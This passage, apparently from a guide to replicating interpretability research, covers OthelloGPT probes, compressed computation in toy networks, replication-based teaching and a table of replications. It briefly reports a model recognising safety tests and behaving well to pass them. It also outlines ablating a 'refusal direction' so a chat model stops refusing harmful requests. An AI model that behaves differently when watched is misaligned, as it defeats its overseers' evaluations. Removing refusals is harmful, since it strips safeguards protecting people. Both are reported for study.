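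Other evidence suggests that the network doesn't always rely on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest layer at which the legal moves were right. From about the midpoint of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. It still happened when they required the probe to be right only about the squares that determine which moves are legal. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. However, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

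*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examines how the network works out the state of the board. It argues that the network uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board, although the researchers couldn't rule out that it also uses a more compact algorithm. Nanda's neuron fits this description, since it responds to one arrangement of three squares on one diagonal. The network can therefore represent the board accurately even if it computes it piecemeal. The Othello results give more support for a "world model" if the term means only that the network represents the board than if it means a general procedure for updating it.

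Later studies mostly concern the weaker sense. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. It reports up to 99 percent accuracy in matching their internal representations to the board without labelled examples. The representations were also similar across models, so the original finding is unlikely to have been a quirk of one network.

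*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) compared linear probes with sparse autoencoders. Early layers mainly captured fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while later ones tracked changes to the discs. The paper favours autoencoders because probes mainly detect whatever helps with the classification they were trained on. That fairly describes how the colour probe went wrong, but autoencoders have the reliability problems described in the previous section, and somebody still has to interpret what they find.

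### From a replication to a 16-hour sprint

In early 2025 Alfred Wong wanted to practise machine learning by replicating a paper, with no plans for original research. Wong (2025) reduced the board to 6 × 6. He estimated that the compute needed to run the network grows with the sixth power of the board's side, so the smaller board required less than a fifth as much. He trained a network of about six million parameters on two million random games without passes. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.03 percent of the time.

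Wong's mine/theirs/empty probes reached over 98 percent accuracy. Nanda's method subtracts the "mine" direction from the "theirs" direction. Wong tried to improve on it by training a probe specifically to distinguish the two on occupied squares, but this probe did slightly worse. He guessed that empty squares carry useful information, because a disc with few neighbours has had few chances to change colour. He also found a neuron that detected a legal move at F2 from an opposing disc at F3 and a friendly one at F4.

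After the replication, Wong wanted to know how the network computes the board, a question Nanda had also raised. The natural method, updating the board after each move, would take 31 sequential steps on the small board, but the network's representation was nearly complete after about five layers. Wong trained many more probes but made little progress. To force a result, he set himself the application task for Nanda's stream of MATS, a research training programme, with a limit of 16 hours over two days. He also narrowed the question to how the network computes that a square is empty.

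Wong looked for attention heads whose output lay along the probe's "empty" directions. Over half the output of one head in the third layer lay along the direction for a single square, D5. The head attended to the move at D5 if someone had played there and otherwise to the first move of the game. At the end of the 16 hours, he could describe this pattern but couldn't work out the mechanism from the weights, and he called the conclusion "fairly lacklustre".

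Wong got a clearer result after correcting his earlier analysis, which had assumed that the network's original position vectors kept their meaning in later layers. When he found that they didn't, he trained new probes for the latest move and for position in the game, and used them to re-examine the head's weights. The head writes "D5 is not empty" when it attends to a move at D5, and "D5 is empty" when it attends to the first move by default.

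Wong lists three linear features as new: squares that the latest move captured, the latest move itself, and a compressed form of position. Nanda and colleagues had already reported the first in 2023, as "flipped". Wong searched the literature only after the sprint, and remarks that it makes more sense to search first. The latest move is not a very surprising feature, because it is the network's current input, but it was useful to learn that a probe could still read it in every layer.

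He also points out a problem with his finding. The network has already computed which squares are empty after its first attention stage, so it is unclear why a head two layers later should recompute one of them. He proposes ablating the head to see whether the board representation or the predicted moves get worse.

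## Compressed computation: a toy-model claim that a re-examination disputed

The Othello re-analysis strengthened the original paper's main claim, whereas a 2025 re-examination of another toy model weakened the original claim about that model. The model was a small network that appeared to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, but its success turned out to depend on an unintended term in its training targets.

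Computation in superposition means that a network calculates more non-linear functions than it has neurons, which goes further than storing features in superposition. Each neuron takes part in several functions, which works only if few inputs are active at once. Researchers had theories of how this could happen and wanted a small trained network that did it.

### One hundred functions, fifty neurons

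In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. To test it, they needed networks whose mechanisms they already knew, so they built this toy model.

The input is a list of 100 features. Each is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each feature a direction of length one in a residual stream of 1,000 numbers. An MLP with 50 ReLU neurons reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and the transpose of $W_E$ then converts the stream back into 100 outputs. Training adjusts only the MLP's weights, to minimise the squared difference from the target

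$$y_i = x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$$

The stream already carries $x_i$, so the MLP seems to have only the 100 ReLUs left to compute.

The obvious solution is to give each neuron one function and ignore the other 50. To judge whether a trained network does anything cleverer, a learner needs the loss of this naive solution. An ignored feature contributes an average squared error, when active, of

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6}$$

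Half the features contribute this and half contribute nothing, so the average is $1/12$, or about 0.0833 per feature. This figure is the loss divided by the probability that a feature is active. If that probability is 0.01, a program that reports the ordinary mean squared error will print about 0.0008.

The trained network reached about 0.06. It treated all the features nearly alike, whereas the naive solution would have handled half of them perfectly. For an input of 1, it gave an output of about 1.6 instead of the correct 2. These results suggested that the 50 neurons were jointly computing all 100 functions.

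Braun and colleagues called the phenomenon "compressed computation" because they suspected that their network depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. Their experiments on this proved more complicated than expected, and they left the question open.

### The hidden term in the targets

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to the random matrix. Stefan Heimersheim, a core contributor to the original paper, supervised the work, which began in two mentorship programmes for new researchers. The first version appeared online in June 2025.

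The 100 random directions are not exactly at right angles. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03. Passing the input through $W_E$ and back therefore returns a slightly scrambled copy, $x - Mx$. The entry $M_{ij}$ is minus the overlap between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, and the diagonal of $M$ is zero. The MLP has to make up the difference, so its real target is

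$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$$

For example, suppose features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.03 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The stream then adds 0.03 to output 2, which should be zero, and the MLP has to subtract that 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues removed the embedding and the residual stream, then trained a plain network with 100 inputs, 50 neurons and 100 outputs directly on this target. The network reproduced the original results. They could now change $M$ without changing anything else.

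| Mixing matrix $M$ | Result with sparse inputs |
|---|---|
| Computed from a random embedding | Beats the naive loss |
| Random numbers with standard deviation 0.02 | Beats the naive loss in a similar pattern |
| Random but symmetric | Matches the original results almost exactly |
| Zero | Does not beat the naive loss |
| Random, with the standard deviation varied from 0 to 0.08 | Loss falls up to about 0.03, then rises |
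| Non-zero at first, then zero during further training | Loss returns to the naive level immediately |

The last row tests a possible defence of the original claim. Mixing might have helped the network find a good way to compute the ReLUs, which it could then use without the mixing. If so, the network should have kept its advantage on the clean targets, at least for a while.

These results also suggest a different explanation for why a stream of 1,000 dimensions worked. Braun and colleagues chose that width because the trained network beat the naive solution there, and they attributed the worse performance of narrower streams to interference. The overlaps shrink as the stream gets wider, and at 1,000 dimensions they are close to the most favourable size. If mixing produces the advantage, a much wider stream should remove it, whereas if interference is only an obstacle, a wider stream should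 help or make no difference. A learner could test this on the original architecture by changing only the stream's width.

### Why mixing lowers the loss

A case with two features and one neuron shows how giving the network more to fit can reduce its error. Suppose that one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1 or −1, and that both off-diagonal entries of $M$ equal $m > 0$.

Let the neuron add the two inputs together and write $(1+m)/2$ to both outputs. When feature 1 has the value 1, the targets are 1 and $m$, so each output is wrong by $(1-m)/2$. When feature 1 has the value −1, the neuron is inactive and the targets are 0 and $-m$, which gives a squared error of $m^2$. Feature 2 behaves in the same way, so the average loss is

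$$L(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(1-m)^2}{2} + m^2\right]$$

Without mixing, this is 0.25, the same as for a neuron that computes one function and ignores the other. It falls to 0.167 at $m = 1/3$ and is back at 0.25 by $m = 2/3$. Moderate mixing helps because it makes the two features' targets more alike, so one neuron can serve both. With more mixing, the errors on negative inputs outweigh this benefit. The trained networks' loss also falls and then rises as the mixing increases. Overlaps of 0.03 are large enough to matter because each feature overlaps with 99 others, and the combined length of those overlaps is about 0.3.

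The weights of the trained networks are consistent with this explanation. Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions the neurons read and write lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space spanned by the eigenvectors of $M$ with positive eigenvalues (those that $M$ rescales without reversing). In the two-feature case, this space is the line along $(1,1)$, the direction the shared neuron reads.

The researchers also built a network by hand using only $M$, which they factorised into two matrices, one of which has no negative entries. This network's loss was below 0.0833 over a range of mixing strengths, but it was still higher than the trained network's, and the weights were less sparse. The researchers therefore don't claim to have fully explained the trained network, and they included "probably" in the title.

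They also note that the 0.0833 figure applies to clean targets, and that they did not work out the naive solution's loss on mixed ones. In the two-feature case, the naive loss rises with mixing, to $(1+3m^2)/4$, so a corrected baseline would probably make the trained network's advantage on mixed targets look larger. But that advantage would still not show that the network computes all the ReLUs. The runs with $M=0$ are better evidence because the baseline is exact there.

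A short argument also explains why those runs had to fail when only one feature is active at a time. For a positive input, the outputs are the input's value multiplied by a column of

$$P = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}})$$

The ideal $P$ is the 100 × 100 identity matrix. But every column of $P$ is a combination of the same 50 output directions, one for each neuron, so the rank of $P$ is at most 50. By a standard result in linear algebra, the squared entries of $P - I$ must add up to at least 50. Averaging over the features and their values gives a loss of at least $\frac{50}{100}\cdot\frac{1}{6}$, which is 0.0833 again, so training cannot beat the naive solution under these conditions.

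### Sparse and dense inputs

The networks learned two different solutions, depending on how often features were active during training. When a feature's probability of being active was below about 0.05, combinations of neurons handled every feature, each at around 70 percent of the correct strength. This solution looked like computation in superposition. When the probability was above about 0.2, the network usually used one neuron for each of 50 features and barely responded to the rest.

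The second kind of network also beat the naive loss on dense inputs, but for a less interesting reason. It had no biases, but it could imitate them by using the active features to add a roughly constant amount to the outputs it otherwise ignored. Bhagat and colleagues hand-coded a network that did only this, and it matched or beat the trained networks on dense inputs with clean targets.

They found the split by testing each network across a range of sparsity levels. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at its training level, so their results mixed two kinds of solution. That probably explains why performance had seemed to depend so little on sparsity. A learner who trains one network per setting can easily make the same mistake, because plotting each network's final training loss seems natural.

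### Changing what the loss rewards

The re-examination showed that this network was a poor example of computation in superposition, but it didn't show that small networks can't learn to compute in superposition. Lucius Bushnaq, one of the original researchers, suggested changing the loss. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection and trained on the average fourth power of the error instead of the average square.

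Raising the exponent in the loss makes a few large errors count for much more than many small ones. Suppose each of the 100 features is tested in turn with a value of 1. The naive network makes 50 errors of size 1. Another network might give every feature half its correct output and add or subtract about 0.05 at each of the other 99 outputs. The squared errors add up to about 50 for both networks, so their squared loss is about the same. The fourth powers add up to 50 for the naive network and only 6.3 for the other.

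The training results matched this prediction. With squared loss, the network learned half the features and ignored the rest, even without the residual connection. With the fourth-power loss, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the network's. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8, and all gave a similarly even spread of errors. The targets contained no mixing term, so mixing cannot explain the result. Restoring the random embedding without the residual connection made almost no difference.

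The researchers then worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. An active positive feature sends a large positive input to the neurons in its codeword and a small negative one to the others, which the ReLU sets to zero. The output weights recover the feature from the pattern of active neurons. Codewords may share a few neurons, but features are active so rarely that this seldom causes much confusion.

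The researchers moved the activations that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. In every pair they tried, the second feature then had the largest output, so the choice of neurons identifies the feature. They also replaced the weights with a simplified version that used only the list of codewords and three fitted numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. Codewords that a program designed to overlap as little as possible did about as well, at 1.12 times. The exact codewords therefore seem to matter little, but the researchers can't fully explain why the trained network still does slightly better.

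This is much stronger evidence than the original model provided, although "computes 100 functions" still needs qualifying. The network's outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The rank argument also still applies, so on inputs with one active feature the network's total squared error can't be lower than the naive solution's. It does better only if many small errors are preferable to a few large ones, which is a reasonable standard for this purpose. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, a theoretical paper by Hänni and colleagues, also requires a network to compute its functions only to within a small error. Its proposed constructions also use sparse codewords, though for yes-or-no inputs.

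Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim write that until very recently no toy models learned computation in superposition through training. Whether that is true depends on how strictly one defines computation in superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment from the original superposition paper in which a trained network computed the absolute values of sparse features and shared neurons among them. Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, reports another trained network that uses binary codes. The network has to identify which inputs are active, whatever their size, and Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation of it either.

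Heimersheim is an author of the original paper, the re-examination and the fourth-power study, so an independent reimplementation would be useful. The plain network has only 10,000 weights, so a learner could train it four times, using each loss with clean targets and with targets that include the mixing term. Neither follow-up paper reports combining the mixing term with the fourth-power loss, so that run would also be a small extension.

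## What learners gain from replication, and how far it carries beyond toy models

A learner who combines the mixing term with the fourth-power loss has no published plot to compare their results with. Most beginners instead start with guided exercises, such as those in the ARENA course, which supply code with gaps to fill, tests for each function, and worked solutions. A guided exercise and a reimplementation can cover the same finding, but they train different skills.

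### Working with and without an answer key

Suppose a learner is writing a function to compute an induction score in a guided exercise. If the offset is wrong by one, the test fails, and the learner can fix it within minutes. Repeating this cycle many times teaches learners to turn formulas into code, handle multidimensional arrays and use the standard software, and it shows them what a correct result looks like.

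Reimplementing a paper gives learners practice in decisions that an exercise's designers would already have made, including the choice of settings that the paper doesn't mention. Hobbhahn found that the starting biases matter, but someone working through a superposition exercise would receive code that sets them and might never find this out.

The learner also has to judge whether a mismatch is a bug. Unfamiliar frequencies in modular addition, a network that never groks and a lopsided pentagon all look like failures on the first plot, but none of them has to mean a bug. A few checks help to narrow down the cause:

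1. Run the code on a case with a known answer. With two equally important features stored in opposite directions, each active with probability 0.1, the superposition loss should be $p^2/3 \approx 0.0033$. A program that prints half of that is probably averaging over the features instead of adding them up.
2. Train the network again with several other random seeds. If the result appears in only one run out of five, it depends on the starting weights.
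3. If the authors released their trained network, run the new analysis on it. If this gives the published result, the difference probably comes from training.
4. Change one suspect setting at a time, beginning with those the paper leaves out.

A mismatch can remain after all of this, as Jermyn found when he replicated the memorisation experiments. It is better to report the mismatch as unexplained than to adjust the settings until the plot matches and mention only the final run.

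Unlike an exercise, a reimplementation has no ready-made tests to show when it is finished. The mechanism may still be missing when a learner is tempted to stop at a matching plot, as with the rhyme-planning result. Listing the paper's claims in advance, with a test for each, makes it harder to stop too early. Learners also risk stopping too late, and Nanda suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything.

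Mistakes also last longer without an answer key. The learner who rebuilt the induction test on GPT-2 Small started with a wrong formula, which a course's tests would probably have caught at once. Since the 1980s, John Sweller and other educational psychologists have found that novices in subjects such as algebra often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving the same problems unaided. This advantage tends to shrink as learners gain experience, and it can reverse. These findings also support doing guided exercises first and moving on to a reimplementation once the exercises start to feel routine.

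### Courses built on replication

Teachers in neighbouring subjects have built courses around replication. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues, 2021) describes a compulsory course in the University of Amsterdam's master's programme in AI. About 150 students a year take it full-time for four weeks. They work in small groups to reimplement a recent paper and report how well they could reproduce its results. The "transparency" part covers methods for explaining a model's predictions, so the course overlaps with interpretability. Two former students turned their group project into a workshop paper on how such methods disagree.

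The students get a lot of support and have already taken four courses in machine learning and related subjects. Staff choose 10 to 15 papers that have public data, need only a single graphics card and look feasible to replicate in a month. Teaching assistants read the papers beforehand and meet the groups twice a week, and Lucic and colleagues stress that they need excellent programming skills. If a paper's code is already available, the group has to extend the method in some way.

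In the second year, 30 of the 32 groups submitted their reports to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an annual competition that invites people to check papers from leading conferences. The challenge accepted 23 reports in total, nine of them from these groups. Reviewers praised groups for going beyond the original experiments, and several reports questioned the original results. Reviewers mainly criticized the rejected reports for reproducing only a fraction of the paper or adding no new insight. One reviewer couldn't tell whether a group had failed because its setup differed or because its code was wrong.

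These results show that closely supervised students can produce publishable replications early in their training, but not how much the students learned or whether another kind of course would have taught them more. The other evidence is a survey from the first year, which 79 of 149 students answered. About 68 percent were satisfied or very satisfied with the course, compared with 31 percent for its lectures. Several students wrote that they had become more critical of published papers, but nobody tested whether they had become better at finding mistakes.

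The choice of paper may matter as much as the format. In *Teaching Replication*, Frank and Saxe (2012) draw on psychology courses they taught at Stanford and MIT to argue that students should replicate recent findings instead of classic ones. When a class repeats a famous experiment, everyone already knows the answer, so the students and their instructor attribute a different result to the students' mistakes. Nobody knows whether a recent finding will hold, which gives students a reason to care about sample size and other details. By Frank and Saxe's own judgement, more than half of their students' projects were good enough to count as real replications, but they had no comparison group.

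Their criticism applies to many toy-model projects. Induction heads are now a classic finding, and a learner who can't find one in GPT-2 should conclude that their code is wrong. This helps on a first project because bugs are easier to recognise, but it later becomes a limitation because the learner never has to decide whether to believe the paper or their own result.

Psychology students have to decide whether a finding replicated, and the answer is often unclear. In a later graduate course, students replicated 11 findings published in 2015, and the most common outcome was partial support for the original claim. A psychology student with an ambiguous result may need to recruit another hundred participants, whereas someone with a toy model can train several more networks the same day. Toy models are therefore good for practising how to resolve ambiguous results, provided the learner chooses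 a finding that is still uncertain.

The wider research on teaching is also mostly correlational. Pownall, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship*, reviewed 36 papers and found that such teaching was associated with better scientific literacy, more engagement and changes in students' attitudes to science. They had hoped to establish what the teaching caused, but changed their research question because there were too few experiments. Their review also covers lessons about replication and the use of free teaching materials, so only part of it concerns students who carried out a replication themselves.

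Wagge's talk *How do replication projects compare to traditional models of course-based research* describes a more direct test, a US government-funded study that compares replication projects in psychology with traditional student research. The abstract does not give the results.

None of these studies tested people learning mechanistic interpretability, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers could take beginners who had completed the same tutorials and randomly assign them to do more exercises or reimplement a published result. Both groups would then get an unfamiliar analysis and try to find a hidden flaw in it, such as probe labels that are wrong after a player passes in Othello.

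### When an AI assistant writes the code

A learner can now ask an AI assistant to write the whole replication. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment on a similar situation in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who programmed regularly in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programming tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on the 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write a full solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI help.

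The group with the assistant scored 50 percent on average and the other group scored 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The published numbers are slightly inconsistent, since the paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

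The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The researchers think this is because participants without the assistant ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one. Some of these errors, such as calling a function without waiting for its result, came from misunderstanding Trio. Fixing them required understanding how the library worked, and the quiz tested the same ideas.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings to see how people used the assistant, and identified six patterns.

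| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
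| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the average was about 69 percent for the first three groups, roughly the same as for participants without the assistant, and about 33 percent for the other three. This suggests an assistant does little harm to someone who uses it to understand the code. But participants chose how to use it, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The groups are also very small.

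Participants who typed the assistant's code into their own file scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so learners who copy out a tutorial's solution by hand may learn no more than if they had pasted it.

The experiment lasted about an hour and tested knowledge of Trio, a software library, which is only a small part of what a replication teaches. Participants were also told to work as fast as they could, and had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which write and run code with little human involvement, but they didn't test any.

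A replication involves more decisions that a learner can leave to an AI assistant than these programming tasks did. An assistant that writes the code also chooses the starting biases, the amount of weight decay and the way to average the loss, often without mentioning the alternatives. If it then fixes its own errors, the learner sees only a plot that matches the paper and gets little practice in working out why a program fails.

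Using an assistant can also weaken the replication as a check on the paper. The code for the best-known toy models has been public for years, so an assistant may have seen it in training. Even if the learner gives the assistant only the paper's description, it could reproduce the choices made in the original code, including the mistakes, and the result would be closer to a rerun than to the independent reimplementation it appears to be.

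Nanda nevertheless advises beginners to use language models heavily to explain papers, set exercises, criticise the learner's summaries and write research code. He noticed a striking improvement in the researchers he mentors over about six months, and attributes much of it to better AI tools. This is compatible with the experiment, because Shen and Tamkin tested people's understanding without the tools, while Nanda was judging what people could do with them.

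His advice for tutorials is stricter. He tells learners to use a chat assistant only as a tutor and not to copy and paste its code, because the goal is to learn rather than complete the exercises. He considers coding agents tempting but bad for learning. If an AI system wrote most of the code, he also recommends rewriting key experiments by hand before publishing them, in case the AI introduced a bug.

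A reasonable compromise for a first replication is for the learner to write the model, the loss function and the main measurement by hand, and let the assistant produce the plots. The assistant can also suggest reasons why a result might be wrong, for the learner to test. The experiment found the largest loss in debugging skill, which researchers will need if they spend their careers checking AI-written code.

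### Do toy-model results carry over?

Even learners who do all the work themselves may be learning about something that exists only in toy models. Nanda includes algorithmic toy models in his 2025 list of fads because he thinks the field has already learned their main lesson, that they are sometimes interpretable. He also doubts that more specific findings will generalise, because the models are so artificial. His criticism extends beyond toy models, since the list also includes finding circuits by intervening on a model's components and making small improvements to sparse autoencoders.

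He also doubts the goal that made toy models attractive, a complete account of how a network works. He now thinks large models have some understandable structure behind their important behaviour, along with a very long tail of minor heuristics. An explanation that ignores the tail can still be useful, but it can't support guarantees about what the model will do.

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind made a similar case in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move away from full reverse engineering towards problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, and measuring progress with "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models that stand in for a larger goal. Because Nanda leads the team, this is a fuller version of his argument, not independent support for it.

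The main example is Anthropic's safety testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got the best direction by comparing activations on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This partly repaired the test, even though the researchers understood very little of the model as a whole.

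Google DeepMind also lists obstacles to fully explaining a modern language model. The model's features may be spread across several layers, and when a researcher removes one component, others may compensate. The model may also produce long chains of reasoning, use tools and respond to what it finds. A transformer that adds two numbers in a single pass avoids most of these difficulties, so explaining it gives little evidence that anyone can overcome them.

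Some kinds of toy-model findings carry over to larger models better than others. The method for adding numbers modulo 113 is specific to that task, and later teams disagreed about which algorithm the networks used even for that task. Induction heads have carried over much better, although larger models may use a different mechanism to produce the same behaviour.

General ideas and warnings seem to carry over from toy models to larger ones better than detailed mechanisms do. The Othello re-analysis showed that a probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, which can happen with a model of any size. The DeepMind team cites Othello's linear world model as an example of interpretability research finding something unexpected.

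The team's experience with sparse autoencoders is another example. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active latents. It later decided that these scores gave little indication of what the method was useful for. Its results on practical tasks were mixed. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Conjecture's synthetic experiments had already shown in 2022 that an autoencoder could reconstruct its inputs well using the wrong directions. This toy result was an early warning about relying on reconstruction accuracy, though it wasn't enough to predict how useful autoencoders would be on language models.

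Toy models are especially useful when a researcher needs to know which parts of an explanation are real. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used one to study interference weights, which are apparent connections between features that arise only because the features' directions overlap. The pentagon from the superposition experiments shows the problem. If its five columns have length one, the first row of $W^{\top}W$ is

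$$(1,\; 0.31,\; -0.81,\; -0.81,\; 0.31)$$

The experimenter generated the features independently, so the four connections in this row are side effects of squeezing five features into two dimensions. Someone who didn't know that could conclude that feature 1 promotes features 2 and 5 and suppresses features 3 and 4. A researcher who found similar numbers in a language model would have no list of true connections to check them against. A method for separating real connections from interference should therefore work on the toy model before anyone trusts it on a language model, although passing that test would not be enough.

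Critics of toy models also value known answers. Google DeepMind recommends studying language models that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal, which other researchers then try to discover. These models are much closer to the systems people care about, but the researchers who train them know only the goal, not the mechanism behind it. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much realism is worth giving up for a more complete answer.

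The case for avoiding toy models also depends on what a researcher wants. The DeepMind team hopes its work will be useful within about ten years, and it gives particular weight to the possibility that very advanced AI arrives sooner. Someone who wants to understand neural networks for their own sake, or who expects more time, has less reason to avoid toy models. The team describes ambitious reverse engineering as "one bet among several" and doesn't claim that it is useless or should stop, but argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere.

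This argument is about what to research, so it has less force against a three-day training project. The skills the team considers most useful include forming several hypotheses, designing experiments to distinguish them and trying to disprove a favourite explanation. A learner can practise all of these by comparing the Clock and the Pizza. This practice could plausibly improve their later work on language models, but the team offers its own experience as evidence rather than a measurement.

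### What to replicate next

After one or two toy models, a learner can use similar methods on a language model.

| Toy-model replication | Related language-model project | What becomes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the frequencies that a modular addition network uses | Remove the direction that makes a chat model refuse requests | Someone has to judge whether a written answer counts as a refusal |
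| Read the Othello board with linear probes | Train probes to separate true statements from false ones | A probe may detect something that merely accompanies truth |
| Compare a sparse autoencoder's dictionary with the true features | Use a ready-made autoencoder to find a secret word that a model was trained to hide | Only the word is known, not how the model stores it |

The refusal result is a good starting point because it makes a clear prediction. The learner runs a chat model on harmful and harmless requests, averages the activations for each set and subtracts one average from the other. Scaling the difference to length one gives a direction $r$. Removing it from an activation vector $h$ takes one line of code:

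$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

If this direction controls refusal, the model should stop refusing harmful requests when the learner applies the edit throughout the network. It should still answer ordinary questions sensibly, because an edit that damages the whole model might also prevent refusals.

The experiment needs a control, such as removing the difference in activations between two other sets of prompts, like questions about history and questions about cooking. This is a better control than removing a random direction because the activations really vary along that difference, as they do along $r$. Removing a random direction from a vector of 4,096 numbers removes on average only 1/4,096 of its squared length, or about 0.02 percent, so it would hardly affect the model even if refusal had nothing special to do with $r$.

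Random directions are a more useful control when the edit adds a vector, since the learner can give both vectors the same length. Nanda's guide gives the example of a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The method's developers thought it worked because it added a meaningful direction. Later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because any vector that large disrupted the model.

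The secret-word project needs a different kind of baseline. Before examining the model's internals, the learner should try to find the word by asking the model ordinary questions. Otherwise, a learner who finds it with an autoencoder can't tell whether the autoencoder was necessary. According to Nanda, when teams competed to uncover a model's hidden goal, teams using interpretability came first and third, and a team that studied only the model's behaviour came second.

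Frank and Saxe's advice to choose uncertain findings applies to both kinds of model. A toy-model result from 2026 that nobody outside the original team has checked may be more instructive to replicate than the refusal direction, which is already a standard exercise. The Amsterdam course's criteria also help in choosing a result. The data should be public, the experiments should run on a single graphics card, and the work should fit the time available. The fourth-power compressed-computation network easily meets these criteria, and a learner who gets a different answer would have a real question to resolve.

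## How often replications found errors or new results

Learners who replicate an uncertain result may hope to find a mistake in it or discover something new. How often replications have done either depends on which attempts one counts.

The table lists published attempts to repeat one of the six toy-model findings or a close follow-up, or to test the explanation on the same kind of network. An extension counts only if the same researchers also repeated the original result. Papers by overlapping teams on the same question count once. The table leaves out course exercises, purely theoretical papers, objections based on an invented example, and tests of sparse autoencoders on very different data. It also leaves out replications known only from a passing remark, such as those of induction heads that Chris Olah mentioned in 2023. Because the table covers only the better-documented cases, its totals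 don't estimate how often replications in general find errors or new results.

| Replicators | Original result | Kind, and time where stated | Did the measurements hold? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and Lieberum | Grokking | Reimplementation, extension | Yes | Added the rotation algorithm |
| Redwood Research | Two-head induction circuit | Re-analysis | Yes, for attention patterns | Changed the interpretation: the circuit is only part of the explanation |
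| Zhong and colleagues | Rotation algorithm | Reimplementation, extension | Yes | Changed the interpretation: similar networks can use another method |
| McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Clock and Pizza | Re-analysis | Not disputed | Changed the interpretation: both may be one algorithm |
| Stander and colleagues | Matrix multiplication in permutation networks | Reimplementation, re-analysis | Yes | Changed the interpretation: cosets |
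| Wu and colleagues | Both accounts of permutation networks | Re-analysis | Yes | Changed the interpretation: one structure explains both sets of findings |
| Six individuals or teams | Superposition | Reimplementation | Yes | Three added results |
| Jermyn | Memorisation in the superposition model | Reimplementation | Partly | Added evidence on what moves the transition |
| Keltin | Every superposition plot | Reimplementation, autumn 2023 to 2024 | Yes | Confirmed only |
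| Cunningham and Riggs Smith | Sparse autoencoders on synthetic data | Reimplementation | Yes | Confirmed only, with open code |
| Nanda, later with Lee and Wattenberg | Othello board representation | Re-analysis, about 20 hours for the first version | Yes | Changed the interpretation: the representation is linear |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Othello board directions | Reimplementation, extension | Yes | Added limits on where edits work |
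| Baldwin | Othello board directions | Reimplementation, extension | Yes | Added edits of the whole board |
| Wong | Othello board directions | Reimplementation, extension with a 16-hour sprint | Yes | Added a partial account of one attention head |
| Bhagat and colleagues | Compressed computation | Reimplementation, re-analysis | Yes | Changed the interpretation: an unintended term explains the low loss |

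There were 20 attempts, counting the six superposition reports separately. Seven changed the interpretation of the original result, eight added a result without changing the interpretation, and five only confirmed the original result.

Outright errors were rarer, and no replicator on the list found a bug that had produced a false published number. Bhagat and colleagues came closest, because the original researchers had not meant to include the extra term in the training targets, but the published loss was correct.

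Such mistakes did exist, but nobody has said who noticed the faulty diagram of induction heads, and a reader's question led Sharkey to correct his formula.

### The measurements held, but the explanations changed

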